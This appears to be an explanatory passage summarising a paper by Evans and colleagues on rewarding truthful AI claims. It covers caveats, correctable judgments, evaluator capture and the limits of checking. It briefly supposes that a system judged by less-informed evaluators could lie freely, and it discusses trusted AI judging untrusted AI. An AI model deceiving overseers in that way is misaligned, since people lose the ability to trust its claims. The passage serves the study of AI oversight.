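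On questions that evaluators can't settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues would penalize overconfident claims and allow cautious ones. They would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. They argue that people need to hear alternative views to correct a mistaken consensus. They recognize that constant caveats would annoy users, but expect the annoyance to encourage developers to build systems that use fewer.

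A text-similarity reward gives no such protection to cautious claims, because a caveat that the reference lacks only adds more unmatched words.

Evans and colleagues also want judgments to be easy to correct. The system and its developers should be able to present evidence, and evaluators should explain at least some of their decisions in public. Many judgments should be provisional, and evaluators should keep reviewing them even if nobody repeats the claim. Otherwise, a bad judgment could permanently discourage systems from saying something true. The paper suggests learning from courts, Wikipedia and prediction markets, but doesn't settle on one institution. It warns that political interests could capture the process and use it for censorship or propaganda.

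These safeguards assume that evaluators understand a subject at least as well as the system they judge. When they don't, they must either penalize claims they can't check, which deprives users of the system's knowledge, or accept them, which lets the system lie freely. Evans and colleagues consider it "very unclear" whether systems trained on claims people can check would also be truthful about claims people can't check. They suggest using trusted AI systems to judge untrusted ones, or training systems to be truthful in ways that don't depend on people checking each statement. Peer prediction with weak experts is one attempt at the second approach.

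They also propose that evaluators remove or reverse a penalty, as far as possible, if a claim later turns out to be true. That is easy to do with a fine. But if a reward has already taught a model not to mention morning light, correcting the record doesn't change the model's answers, so its developers would have to retrain it.
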